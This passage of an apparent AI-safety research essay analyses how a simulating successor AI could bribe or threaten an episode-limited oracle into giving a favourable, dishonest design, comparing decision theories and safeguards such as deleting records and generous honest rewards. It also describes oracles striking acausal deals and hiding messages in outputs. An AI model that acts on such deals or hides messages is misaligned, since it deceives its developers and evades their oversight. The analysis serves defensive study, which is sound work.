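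Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking the oracle for a probability without considering how much each case matters. He believes he is probably in a simulation himself, but he acts mostly as if he weren't, because his choices would have far greater effects in the real world. An episode-limited oracle has no such reason to favour the real world, since its maximum reward is the same in both cases.

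A common doubt about the Solomonoff version is that no program can compute the prior exactly, so agents in a computable universe could not simulate anyone who used it. They could simulate people who used an approximation, but a practical method would probably penalise slow programs, including those that have to simulate a whole universe before making a prediction. The agents might then be unable to influence the methods people use, even if they could influence the exact prior.

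Defenders answer that the agents can reason about a predictor without running it in full. Matolcsi answers that the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations, while the oracle makes reasonable guesses about them. The doubt is weak when the successor has the laboratory's records and an ordinary neural network to re-run. The network wouldn't have to simulate the successor in full either, since it could reason about the successor in general terms.

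*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) is a partial concession from a former sceptic, who had thought that if a good predictor takes simulators seriously, people should too. But Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that a computer inside the world is running it, so its hypotheses have to explain why the data come from a robot or a brain and not from the inside of a star. Simulators would explain this, because they care about decision makers.

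The post quotes an argument by Dai about a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of a planet. The real planet and each simulation might need programs of about the same length, so the simulations would have far more weight in total. In the comments, the post's author denies that running a trillion simulations gives the hypothesis a trillion times the weight of running one. A program also has to specify which simulation it describes, and numbering a trillion of them takes about 40 bits, which could cancel the advantage of having so many.

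The post also argues that a predictor should gradually learn that it is not in a simulation as important moments pass without interference. In Dai's argument, however, the simulators could end each simulation soon after interfering and start a new one from the current state of the real planet, so the total weight of the simulations would not fall.

The post concludes that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", partly because the simulators must meet many conditions. Their universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and they have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. A successor would not have to meet these conditions, because it would exist in the same universe as the oracle. Its simulations and the real episode would have the same physical laws and early history, so the programs describing them would differ mainly in how they locate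 the oracle's input.

If the successor does run the simulations, that difference could determine how likely the oracle is to be simulated. If it takes ten more bits to specify the simulated inputs, taken together, than the real one, the probability would be about 0.1%. If it takes ten fewer bits, the probability would be about 99.9%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, or whether a trained network would weigh the possibilities this way. One commenter on the post expects the first superintelligent systems to rely on rough heuristics and common sense, as people do, and to dismiss such arguments for the same reasons.

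## Whether an oracle that counts only causal effects is exposed

Decision theories differ on what an oracle should do if it thinks it may be in a simulation. Causal decision theory (CDT) looks like the safest for an oracle to follow, because it ignores correlations between an agent and its copies.

The essay *can you control the past* describes a simple case of such a correlation. A deterministic AI wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, move the copy far away and give both the same inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or keep a much smaller sum. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) sends the million, because the copy will then do the same. A CDT agent keeps the smaller sum, because its choice has no effect on the copy.

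A causal oracle would likewise reject the bargains between instances that Rubi and Johannes warn about. It would also resist an argument that would persuade an evidential oracle. Suppose the successor exists only if the real oracle gives the favourable design, and the 1,000 simulated copies are exact. Giving the favourable design is then strong evidence that the simulations exist, and therefore that the oracle is in one of them, where the design earns 1 instead of 0.85. An evidential oracle values the favourable design at (0.85 + 1,000 × 1)/1,001, or 0.99985, and the honest design at only 0.90, because an honest answer would show that there are no simulations. A causal oracle doesn't count this evidence in the favourable design's favour, because its choice can't move it from the laboratory into a simulation.

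### When the chooser may be the simulation

In a simulated episode, the simulator reads the oracle's answer and then sets the reward, so the answer causes the reward and isn't just correlated with it. An oracle that counts only causal effects has to count this one if it gives some probability to being in such an episode.

Decision theorists have found the same gap in the usual causal argument about Newcomb's problem, which is that CDT recommends taking both boxes because the predictor has already filled them. The predictor might work by simulating the chooser, so the chooser could be the simulation, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024). Taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real one if the chooser is simulated, and loses $1,000 if the chooser is real. If the chooser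 considers the two equally likely, the expected gain from taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Much less doubt would be enough, because taking one box is better whenever the probability of being the simulation is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues also describe a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. It tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random on heads, and simulates the chooser on tails. The probability of being the simulation is then 1/4 under narrow SSA and 1/3 under SIA. Both are far above 0.1%, so CDT recommends taking one box either way.

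Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about nearly perfect predictors, which he thinks could only work by simulating the chooser's thoughts. He contrasts them with a predictor that sorts people into categories and relies on how others in each category have chosen. People facing that predictor have no reason to think they are simulations, so Neal thinks they should take both boxes. But he is not sure that the right decision is the same for an AI as for a human.

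Neal's argument for taking one box works only if the simulated chooser cares about the real one, who gets the money. A simulated chooser that cares only about itself gains nothing from either choice. It should therefore decide as though it were real, and causal decision theory then recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a person, but an episode-limited oracle is designed to have it. A predictor that simulated the oracle to decide how to reward the real one would therefore have no influence over the oracle.

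A successor avoids this obstacle by giving the reward inside the simulated episode. The oracle then doesn't need to care about any other instance, because the reward it causes is its own. An agent that cared only about what happens in the real world would be safe from this. Kovarik and colleagues point out that threats like the one against Dr. Evil don't work on such an agent, even when it is in a simulation. They think an AI's designer would naturally want it to care only about the real world. But to keep an episode-limited oracle from planning for the future, its developers have told it to care about the current episode, wherever that takes place, so a simulated reward counts in full.

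Armstrong remarked that even a CDT agent can behave rather like a functional decision theorist if it doesn't know which instance it is and asks which policy would be best for all its copies to run. Capture requires less than this, because an oracle that never considers its copies' interests can still be unsure which reward its own answer will cause.

### Short-sighted agents that don't know where they are

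*Open Problems with Myopia*, a post about agents that care only about immediate reward, gives two examples in which uncertainty about their position makes such agents act as though they cared about others.

In the first example, pressing a button gives an agent 1 unit of reward and takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. A short-sighted agent should press it. It might refrain if it reasoned that its predecessor thinks as it does and so would also have refrained. If both refrain, the agent is 9 units better off than if both press. Causal decision theory (CDT) rules out this reasoning, because the agent's choice can't affect what its predecessor has already done.

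Suppose instead that pressing the button takes 10 units of reward from every agent after time step 1,000. An agent that isn't sure of the time might be one of them, so pressing could reduce its own reward. It should refrain if it thinks the probability that it is past step 1,000 is more than 10%, because its expected loss would then exceed the 1 unit it would gain. CDT no longer helps, because the agent would be causing its own loss.

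The second example is a prisoner's dilemma between two short-sighted agents, Alice and Bob. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Then suppose the game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions, rewarding Alice for what Bob did and Bob for what Alice did. If only one defects, each expects (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Cooperating is now better whatever the other does, because it earns 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector. The post compares this to Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair arrangements because they don't know which position they will occupy.

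The post states confidently that CDT agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and refuse counterfactual muggings, but says only that they "might" ignore uncertainty about their position. A commenter expects current training methods, given suitable environments, to teach reward-seeking AIs to defect in prisoner's dilemmas. The commenter is less hopeful that training will teach an AI to ignore capture. The answers that capture encourages will probably also earn reward in training, so there may be little or no pressure to ignore it.

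### Simulators that exist whatever the oracle answers

An oracle's exposure depends on whether its answer affects the simulator's existence. The calculations below use the rewards from the earlier example. They do not come from the literature, but published work on imperfect recall provides a partial check. (Imperfect recall includes cases where an agent can't tell which of several decision points it has reached.)

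Suppose another laboratory's AI has obtained this oracle's weights and records and wants the same favourable design. Whether that AI runs simulations doesn't depend on what this oracle says. A causal oracle then faces the same choice as in the earlier example and prefers the favourable design when *p*, its probability of being in a simulation, is above about 0.048.

Let the probability that the simulator exists be *s* = 0.01 and the number of simulations be *N* = 1,000. The two ways of counting instances then lead to different answers:

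| Rule for counting instances | Probability of being in a simulation | Value of honest design | Value of favourable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, narrow reference class | 1% | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| SIA | 91% | 0.08 | 0.99 |

A causal oracle stays honest under SSA but gives in under SIA, where it would do so at any *s* above 1 in 20,000.

When the simulator exists regardless of what the oracle answers, an evidential oracle makes the same choices as a causal one. Its copies will answer as it does, but their answers affect neither its own reward nor the simulator's existence. Causal decision theory therefore adds no protection in this case. Such a simulator would have to know a great deal about the oracle, though, which is hard for an agent without the laboratory's records.

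The disagreement between SSA and SIA remains even if someone chooses a rule for the oracle in advance, without using self-locating beliefs. If they average the rewards over all the instances in each possible world, the honest rule gives 0.89 and the favourable rule gives 0.85, as under SSA. If they add the rewards instead, the honest rule gives 0.90 and the favourable rule gives 0.85 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.85, which agrees with SIA.

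Counting the same thing in both the probability and the payoff leads to errors. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) has an example in which a coin toss determines how often someone wakes, and they can't tell the wakings apart. If the coin lands heads, they wake once, and choosing "left" pays 5. If it lands tails, they wake twice, and choosing "right" pays 2 each time. Before the toss, left is worth 2.5 and right is worth 2. On waking, an EDT agent that uses SIA-style reasoning values left at 1/3 × 5, or about 1.7, and right at 2/3 × 2 × 2, or about 2.7. It chooses right because it counts the second waking in the probability of tails and again in the payoff.

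An oracle that made this mistake would be extremely easy to capture. If it used SIA and EDT and valued the total reward of all its copies, it would give in even if *s* were only about 1 in 20 million. An episode-limited oracle avoids this mistake because it never adds its copies' rewards to its own.

### A simulator that exists only if the oracle gives in

In the eight-step argument, the simulator is the successor that this oracle designs. The probability that the simulator exists therefore depends on *q*, the oracle's credence that the real instance gives the favourable design.

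The oracle's choice still has no causal effect on *p*. If the oracle is real, a favourable answer will lead to simulations, but their rewards will go to other instances. If it is in a simulation, the answer that led to the simulator is already in the past. The threshold therefore remains 0.048, but *p* now depends on how the oracle expects itself to answer.

An oracle that counts only causal effects does whatever it is already sure it will do. If it is sure it will be honest, it expects no simulations and gives the honest design. If it is sure it will give in, the favourable design is worth 0.99985 to it and the honest one about 0.0009, so it gives in, and the simulations it expects take place.

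Decision theorists call a policy "ratifiable" if an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to do something else. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reports that every game of imperfect recall has at least one causal equilibrium, a set of strategies that passes this kind of test. The oracle therefore has at least one self-consistent policy, but if it has more than one, the result gives no basis for choosing between them.

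Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) contains the best-known decision problem involving this kind of circular reasoning. A driver must leave the highway at the second exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one. If he must either always exit or always continue, his best plan is to continue and spend the night at the motel.

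But when the driver reaches an exit, he reasons that since he planned to continue, he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving now would be worth 2 on average, which is more than the motel is worth. But if he is someone who leaves at exits, he would never have reached the second one, so he must be at the first and should continue. Each expectation about his own behaviour gives him a reason to do the opposite. The oracle's expectations instead give it a reason to act as expected, because expecting to give in makes it more likely that the oracle is in a situation where giving in benefits it.

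The driver does better if he can choose at random. His best plan is to leave with probability 1/3 at each exit, which is worth 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein define consistent beliefs by how often he would be in each place if he made the trip many times, which puts him at the first exit 60% of the time. If he treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, which averages to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two are equal, so he has no reason to change his plan.

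Piccione and Rubinstein regard the driver's situation as paradoxical because he may want to change his plan if he reconsiders all of it at an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ but are not inconsistent. The relevant calculation for a causal oracle holds the choice at the other exit fixed, because on the causal view, as *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes it, changing one's action now causes no change at other decision points that look the same.

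### How little doubt is enough

The self-confirming honest answer holds only if the oracle is confident enough in it. With 1,000 simulations, as in the earlier calculation, the oracle abandons it if *q* exceeds 0.048 under narrow SSA or 0.00005 under SIA. Piccione and Rubinstein's consistent beliefs correspond to SIA, so they give the lower threshold.

An oracle that isn't sure which counting rule is right may also be vulnerable. Suppose it gives SSA 90% credence and SIA 10%, and thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the real instance gives the favourable design. The probability that it is in a simulation is then about 0.1% under SSA and 50% under SIA. The average, weighted by credence, is about 5.1%, just enough for the oracle to give in. Averaging may not be the right way to handle such uncertainty, but an oracle that does it can be captured even if it strongly favours SSA.

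At the threshold, the two designs are equally good, so a causal oracle could choose between them at random. This policy is ratifiable but unstable, because a small change in *q* in either direction makes one design better.

Randomness has the opposite effect in one of Neal's versions of Newcomb's problem. The predictor runs three simulations of a chooser who can randomise, and follows the majority choice. The chooser does best by taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. If the chooser considers raising that probability slightly, taking both boxes becomes more attractive, which brings the probability back down. An oracle has no such correction and would tend to end up at one extreme or the other.

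A theorem by Oesterheld and Conitzer, which Cooper and colleagues restate, can be used to check the number of self-confirming policies. It applies to causal agents that use SIA and whose instances all share one goal. For these agents, a policy is ratifiable exactly when a small shift toward any available action would not increase the expected payoff, as judged before the decision.

To apply the theorem, suppose for a moment that the oracle values the total reward of all its instances, and that each gives the favourable design with probability *x*. The expected total is

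0.90 − 0.05*x* + 1,000*x*².

The last term contains *x* twice because the real instance has to give the favourable design for the simulations to exist, and each simulated instance has to give it to earn its reward. The rate of change is −0.05 + 2,000*x*, which is negative at *x* = 0 and positive at *x* = 1. A small shift away from honesty at *x* = 0, or toward it at *x* = 1, would therefore lower the total, so both policies are ratifiable. A third ratifiable policy is at *x* = 0.000025, where the rate of change is zero.

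An oracle that values only its own reward also has three ratifiable policies, but its balance point is twice as high, at *x* = 0.00005, because the real instance gets no benefit from making rewards available to its copies.

The theorem implies that the policy with the highest payoff is always ratifiable, but other policies can be ratifiable too. Cooper and colleagues describe a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which one twin, Dorothea, models the other as running simulations of her. Her ratifiable policies are to never cooperate, to cooperate about 36% of the time, and to cooperate about 88% of the time. Of all possible policies, the 88% policy is the best for her and the 36% policy is the worst. An oracle that only checks whether its answer is self-consistent could therefore settle on one that is bad by the oracle's own standards.

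### Threats and bribes

A policy-level reasoner, which picks the rule that would work best if all its instances followed it, can avoid some of these bad answers. It can evaluate what would happen if every instance were honest, while a causal oracle treats its expectations about other instances as fixed.

Suppose the successor relies on a threat. In its simulations, the honest design earns 0 and the favourable design earns only 0.5, less than the 0.90 an honest oracle would get in the laboratory. If every instance gives the honest design, people never build this successor, so the threat is never carried out. The only episode is the real one, and the reward is 0.90. If every instance gives the favourable design, the average reward is about 0.50, so a policy-level reasoner that cares about the average ignores the threat.

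A causal oracle might not stay honest. If it expects to give in, it thinks it is almost certainly in a simulation, where the favourable design earns 0.5 and the honest design earns nothing. It therefore gives in, even though it would have expected 0.90 if it had been confident of staying honest. With this smaller reward, a causal oracle chooses the favourable design only if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

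The policy-level reasoner is better at resisting threats than a causal oracle, but with these numbers it is easier to bribe. If the favourable design earns 1 in the simulations, always giving that design earns an average of 0.99985, compared with 0.90 for honesty. The policy-level reasoner therefore accepts the bribe, even if it did not already suspect that it was in a simulation. A causal oracle that was confident of its own honesty would refuse, because it would expect no simulations.

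The bribe works only if the simulated reward is above about 0.90005. A successor could easily offer the maximum reward of 1, since writing a 1 in memory takes no more computing power than writing a 0.5, so it would have little reason to rely on threats. But if the honest design already earned 1 in the laboratory, no simulated reward could raise the average above that, and a policy-level reasoner would have no reason to accept.

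These comparisons assume that the policy-level reasoner cares about the average reward across episodes. If it cares about the total, even a simulated reward of 0.01 is a good offer, because 1,000 such rewards add up to 10 and honesty earns only 0.90. If it cares only about episodes in the real laboratory, it gives the honest design whatever the successor offers. The objective "Maximise the reward in the current episode" doesn't determine which of these is correct, so a policy-level oracle needs a further rule for weighing its instances.

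Removing the simulator by being honest also works only if the simulator's existence depends on the oracle. A simulator that exists anyway might not run simulations if it could tell that the oracle would never give in. But if it values the simulations for their own sake, it will run them whatever the oracle's policy is, and the case with a fixed *s* applies again.

An evidential oracle with exact copies makes the same choices as the averaging policy-level reasoner in both the threat and the bribe. A causal oracle with SIA can choose differently from an evidential oracle with SSA. If *q* is 1 in 100,000, the causal oracle thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in a simulation and stays honest, while the evidential oracle takes the bribe. This is consistent with *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), which states that CDT combined with SIA has the same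 equilibria as EDT combined with narrow SSA, provided that no agent faces two indistinguishable decisions in one run of the game. Capture violates this condition because the real episode and its re-runs all occur in a single history.

### If the oracle ignores its influence on other agents

A stricter form of CDT, lonely causal decision theory, seems better suited to blocking both offers. An agent following it ignores its correlations with others, as in ordinary CDT, and also treats other agents' decisions as beyond its influence. Rubi and Johannes think this would be ideal for an oracle. An oracle's answers affect the world through the people who react to them, so an oracle that ignores that influence has no reason to manipulate anyone.

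In a simulated episode, the reward may depend on a decision by the successor. A lonely oracle would assume that its answer can't change that decision. Suppose that before choosing, it thinks there is a 30% chance that it will give the favourable design. It then expects an average simulated reward of 0.3 whichever design it considers. The favourable design has no advantage, so capture fails even if the oracle is almost certain that it is in a simulation.

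But the real reward also depends on agents, because it depends on the members of the panel. By the same reasoning, the lonely oracle expects a mark of 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.885 whichever design it gives, and would expect the same for a page of nonsense. The assumption that prevents capture therefore also removes the oracle's reason to give the honest design.

The developers could restore the oracle's reason to answer well by having a program set the reward. After an erasure, for example, software could compare the oracle's answer with the design that a research team had produced. If the oracle doesn't regard this program as an agent, it can recognise that a better answer would earn a higher score.

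A successor could also use a script, written before each simulated episode, that gives a reward of 1 for the favourable design and 0 for the honest one. The successor's decision would then come before the answer, and no agent would act between the answer and the reward. A lonely oracle would count this effect as an ordinary causal oracle does, and would give in at the same threshold of about 4.8%.

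The oracle might still be safe if it regarded the laboratory's program as a machine and the successor's script as part of an agent. But it would have to know which program was scoring its answer, and a successor that can reproduce the episode faithfully will have hidden that. The oracle would be useless if its definition of "agent" were broad enough to cover both programs, and exposed if the definition were so narrow that it covered neither.

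Lonely causal decision theory is also poorly suited to designing a successor, because the successor is itself an agent. The oracle would assume that its design doesn't influence the successor's decisions, so it would expect a safe design and a dangerous one to behave the same way. It could still predict which design a research team would produce, since that doesn't require it to judge how the successor would behave. But it might have to model the researchers in detail, and if it treated those models as agents, it would assume that adjusting its own calculations couldn't change what they did.

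Rubi and Johannes also don't know how to train an oracle to ignore both causal and acausal influence, and they think such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default. They hope that training will at least produce ordinary causal reasoning. But when the correct answers in training don't depend on the oracle's predictions, a clever acausal oracle would give the same answers as a causal one, so developers couldn't tell from good training performance which kind they had built.

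## Safeguards and what each one leaves open

Capture requires all eight steps of the argument, so a safeguard has to break only one of them. Some proposals change what the oracle values (step 7) or how it makes decisions (step 8). Others change the request or the laboratory's procedures to make the simulations less likely or less influential. The calculations below are illustrative and use the rewards from the earlier example. In the laboratory, the honest design earns 0.90 and the favourable one earns 0.85. In each of the successor's 1,000 re-runs, the honest design earns 0 and the favourable one earns 1.

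### Tying the objective to the real episode

Under step 7, the oracle values reward in a simulated episode as much as reward in the original one. Developers could instead try to build an oracle that values only reward in the original episode. Such an oracle could be 99.9% sure it was in a simulation and still give the honest design, because its answer can affect the original reward only if it is not in a simulation.

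The objective would have to give almost no weight to simulated rewards. Suppose the oracle gives a simulated reward a fraction *w* of the weight it gives a real one. It then prefers the favourable design when *w* × *p* > 0.05 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability of being in a simulation. If *w* is 1%, it prefers that design once *p* is above 83%. If it is certain that there are 1,000 re-runs and considers itself equally likely to be any instance, *w* has to be below 1 in 20,000 to prevent this.

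Armstrong suggested that the developers tell the oracle it is the one in a particular box, answering a particular question at a particular time. They would also tell it to behave "as if you were the Oracle in this box" even if that were false.

A commenter asked what makes "this box" special. If the oracle is a model that learned from examples, a distant superintelligence could have generated both the oracle's current input and all of its training data. A simulated copy of the oracle would receive the same instruction, and to that copy "this box" would mean the simulated one.

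Armstrong replied that the oracle's observations fit both worlds where it is part of a galaxy of stars that follow the laws of physics and worlds where another AI is simulating it. He would have the oracle give the simulated worlds a prior probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise. A small prior might not be enough under the self-indication assumption (SIA), because a simulator could make up for it by running more copies of the oracle. Armstrong accepted that this would fail against a superintelligence able to simulate the whole reachable universe, but he expected it to work against most others.

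The commenter pointed out that this works only if the developers build the zero into the oracle before asking it anything. Putting it in the question doesn't help, because the simulations can include the same text and still give the best score to whatever answer the superintelligence wants. Nelson had listed a built-in axiom like this among the things that could defeat his deterrent against a hostile AI. Here it would protect people, but developers can't simply add an axiom to a neural network that learns its beliefs in training.

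### What a trained reward-seeker would value

In July 2026, OpenAI defined reward-seeking as behaviour in which a model represents its grader and adapts to what it believes the grader rewards. The model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect another objective, such as avoiding modification. The definition does not require the grader to be in the real world.

Training might also produce a model that cares about more than the current episode. It might want reward for every instance that shares its weights, partly because the text it learns from usually refers to an AI by its model name, as if all the instances were one individual. This would make capture easier than step 7 assumes. An oracle that added up the rewards of all its instances would give up 0.05 to secure 1,000 simulated rewards even with proof that it was real.

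Some kinds of training discourage a model from caring about reward beyond its current episode. For example, developers can ask a model to confess, in a separate episode, to any cheating in its main task. A model that cares about its other instances might hide the cheating so that they can use the same trick, but it would then lose reward for the confession. A March 2026 forecast, to which Mallen of Redwood Research contributed, tentatively gives a 55% chance that a near-future reward-seeker would care only about its current episode and a 45% chance that it would care about reward beyond it.

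But this training teaches a model to distinguish its own episode from other episodes, not a real episode from a re-run. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method that Filan (2025) discusses with David Lindner of Google DeepMind, has the same limitation. MONA trains a model to choose each action according to whether a person thinks it is generally good, so that the model doesn't plan several steps ahead to exploit its reward, but a simulator could imitate that person's approval too.

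A commenter under *Open Problems with Myopia* doubted that training would teach an AI to ignore capture, calling the pressure "weak or nil". Suppose a simulator wanted a different answer than the developers did on one training question in 10,000, and giving that answer raised the model's loss by 0.05 each time. The average loss would rise by 0.000005 per question, which is probably too little for training to correct.

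Developers could create more of these cases by telling the model about a simulator that rewards one answer and then rewarding a different one. Mallen suggests using hypothetical cases and tests that tempt the model to misbehave, so that it learns to respond only to incentives from its developers. He also suggests training copies in identical-looking situations with reward functions from different people, and deploying only the copy whose rewards came from the developers. These methods might teach the oracle to ignore simulators in general, or they might teach it that any simulator mentioned in an exercise is really its developers. In the second case, it could still respond to a successor that it believed was genuine.

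### Armstrong's rule for refusing deals

Other safeguards change how the oracle chooses (step 8) and leave its objective alone. Armstrong warned in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* that oracles could defeat both of his oracle designs by cooperating through their reasoning about one another. He did not think CDT would prevent this, because a causal oracle would go along with another oracle that had already committed to a deal. His alternative, anti-functional decision theory (AFDT), has two stages.

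1. The oracle takes some default output and works out what the world would be like if every copy, simulation and equivalent program gave that output.
2. It treats the result as fixed and chooses its own output by its causal effects, as though this choice had no connection with the assumption in the first stage.

In Armstrong's scenario where two oracles design AIs to reward each other, the first oracle assumes it will give its default output. The second would then gain nothing from a manipulative message, so the first expects an honest one. Its best response is to be honest too, so the deal fails.

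The rule also works against a successor that exists only if the oracle gives in. If the default is a blank answer and every instance gives it, nobody builds the successor and there are no simulations. In the second stage, the oracle compares 0.90 with 0.85 and gives the honest design. An ordinary causal oracle that expected to give in would have done so, but AFDT replaces that expectation with the default. The default therefore has to be harmless. If it were the favourable design, the oracle would start by assuming 1,000 re-runs and then give the favourable design because of them.

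The first stage does not remove a simulator that exists whatever the oracle answers. If the oracle assigns a 91% probability to being run by such a simulator, the second stage recommends the favourable design. Armstrong says the oracle's position must be specified before the oracle considers any action or policy, because uncertainty about which instance it is would bring back the policy-level reasoning that AFDT was meant to remove. AFDT therefore relies on the instruction about "this box", and the commenter's objection applies to AFDT as well.

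The rule can also go wrong when another agent bluffs. If the other oracle seems certain to send a manipulative message whatever happens, an oracle using AFDT treats this as a fact and responds in kind. To avoid this, it has to notice that the other oracle has no real interest in sending one. It also has to consider whether some earlier agent built the other oracle to behave that way.

Armstrong warns that AFDT gives the oracle a false picture of the world, because the oracle acts on how others would respond to its default rather than to its actual answer. He accepts this so that the oracle will refuse every deal, but he doesn't recommend AFDT for an aligned agent, since an agent that uses it defects against its own copies. He also expects an agent that uses AFDT to design a successor that doesn't. This is a serious drawback when the task is to design a successor, because the successor might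 be a policy-level reasoner with its own reason to run the simulations.

### Dumb decision theory

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests looking for a "dumb decision theory" that ignores many of the considerations that lead short-sighted agents astray. An agent that followed it would:

- defect against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem
- try to cheat on acausal deals, and be unable to commit itself in advance
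- always think it knows who it is
- refuse counterfactual muggings
- never turn itself into an agent without these properties, or create one.

The third item is meant to block step 6, in which the oracle gives real weight to being in a simulation. A commenter objected that an agent can think it knows who it is and still be sure it is in a simulation. The agent would need a much more specific belief, roughly that life arose naturally on its planet and that no outside intelligence arranged the people who built it. The commenter doubted that developers could yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely, and expected giving an AI a dumb decision theory to be about as hard as aligning it.

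The last item on the list may be more useful here. An oracle that obeyed it could design only successors that were unable to commit themselves and that refused counterfactual muggings. Such a successor would have no reason to run the simulations once it existed, unless it wanted them for their own sake. The item therefore weakens step 3, but it is hard to achieve. According to the post, a causal agent would change its own decision theory, because other theories do better in many situations. Another commenter thinks that long-term values are likely to prevail if an AI reasons for long enough, so it would be difficult to guarantee that such changes won't happen.

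### Planning with only the most probable world

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen and colleagues, proposes an agent that plans using only the world model it considers most probable. The same post suggests that this might avoid uncertainty about the agent's position. The oracle could then think it might be in a simulation and still leave that possibility out of its plans, which would change how it gets from step 6 to step 8.

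If the chance of being in a simulation is 10%, an oracle that weighs both possibilities gives the favourable design. An oracle that plans with only the most probable model considers just the laboratory and gives the honest design. With these rewards, planning this way raises the probability of simulation needed for capture from 4.8% to 50%.

A commenter on the post objected that the method doesn't help an agent that thinks it is probably in a simulation, and a co-author agreed that it doesn't help much. Under SIA, a 1% prior chance of 1,000 simulations raises the probability of being in one to 91%. The method can also make matters worse. Suppose the panel would give the favourable design nothing, so that choosing it would lose the oracle 0.90 in the laboratory, and the simulator offers only 0.10 for it. An oracle that weighs both possibilities chooses that design only if the probability of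 a simulation is above 90%. An oracle using the method ignores the less probable world, so it chooses that design once the probability passes 50%.

The result also depends on what counts as one model. In the SIA example, the 91% is spread over 1,000 simulated episodes, so each has a probability of about 0.09%. The most probable position is the laboratory in a world without a simulator, at 9%. If every position counts as a separate model, the oracle stays honest. But all the simulated episodes lead to the same predictions about reward, so an oracle might easily treat them as one model, which would then be the most probable.

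### Deleting the records

Some of the precautions Armstrong suggested against future AIs that reward oracles don't work here. He proposed asking only for predictions a few minutes ahead, and shutting the oracle down without reward if a hostile AI seemed about to take over. These make it hard for an AI to reach the real reward in time, but an AI that simulates the oracle doesn't need to reach it.

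Deleting the records of the episode is more relevant. It targets step 2, because the successor can't faithfully re-run the episode without the oracle's weights and exact input. Mallen similarly suggests that developers not keep the record of the work of an AI that monitors other AIs, so that no later AI can go back and reward that particular run. He adds that it is unclear how the monitor would weigh incentives that took more computing power to provide, and a simulation is one of these.

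The deletion has to be very reliable if the oracle uses SIA. If the oracle expects to give in, a 1% chance that the records survive has the same effect as the 1% chance of a simulator in the earlier calculation. That chance is too small to matter under narrow SSA, but under SIA it would have to be below 1 in 20,000.

Deleting the oracle's weights is a stronger safeguard than deleting the log of the request. The request may be short enough for the oracle to hide a copy in the design, just as Armstrong's oracles can hide messages in the last digits of their predictions, but the weights would usually be far too large to hide. The developers would also have to delete backups and anything that would allow someone to repeat the training exactly.

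A simulated copy of the oracle would read the same promise to delete the records, so the promise cannot prove to the oracle that it is real. The promise helps only if the oracle thinks laboratories usually keep such promises. Deletion would also prevent investigators from examining the oracle if its design turned out to be dangerous.

### Paying more for honesty

Developers can also make honest answers earn close to the maximum reward, so that a simulator has little to add. This addresses step 8 by changing the value of the two designs. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) recommends a similar approach for any AI whose wants take few resources to satisfy. In its simplified example, an AI will not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything that carries more than a 1% risk of getting 0. The developers give it a reward of 1 after every task,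 plus a small bonus for good work, unless they catch it undermining their control. It then has no reason to rebel unless it thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than the developers are to keep giving the reward.

Raising the honest reward from 0.90 to 0.99 would make a policy-level reasoner that cares about the average reward much harder to bribe. This reasoner compares the reward for honesty with the average it would get from always giving the favourable design, which is 0.99985 if the successor runs the simulations and 0.85 if it doesn't. At 0.90, it accepts the bribe if it thinks the successor is more than 33% likely to run them. At 0.99, that threshold rises to 93%.

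The effect on a causal oracle is smaller. It now loses 0.14 instead of 0.05 in the laboratory by giving the favourable design, so the threshold for *p* rises from 4.8% to about 12%. This assumes that the favourable design still earns 0.85. If the panel gave 0.99 to almost every design, the loss would disappear, and any chance of being in a simulation would be enough for the oracle to give the favourable design. The difference between the two designs' marks protects a causal oracle, so a generous panel also has to be good at finding favourable designs. Suppose it gives 0.99 to every design in which it finds nothing wrong and 0 to the rest. If it catches half of the favourable designs, the threshold is about 33%. If it catches one in twenty, the threshold is 4.7%, slightly below the original 4.8%.

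High rewards are also hard to combine with the counterfactual oracle, which gets no reward unless there is an erasure. If the chance of an erasure is 1%, giving the favourable design lowers the real oracle's expected reward by only 0.0005. The successor can include an erasure in every re-run, so the oracle gives in when *p* is above about 0.05%. Using this oracle to prevent self-fulfilling predictions therefore lowers the threshold for capture by a factor of about 100.

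Redwood Research considers a preference hard to satisfy if someone far away or in the future can influence whether it is met, because developers don't control what happens there. An oracle open to capture has this kind of preference. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, also objects that an AI with many preferences will not be satisfied if even one of them has no limit, just as someone with enough oxygen may still want to keep improving the world. An oracle that values only a capped reward has no unlimited preference, but training might not produce an oracle that simple.

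### Narrower questions
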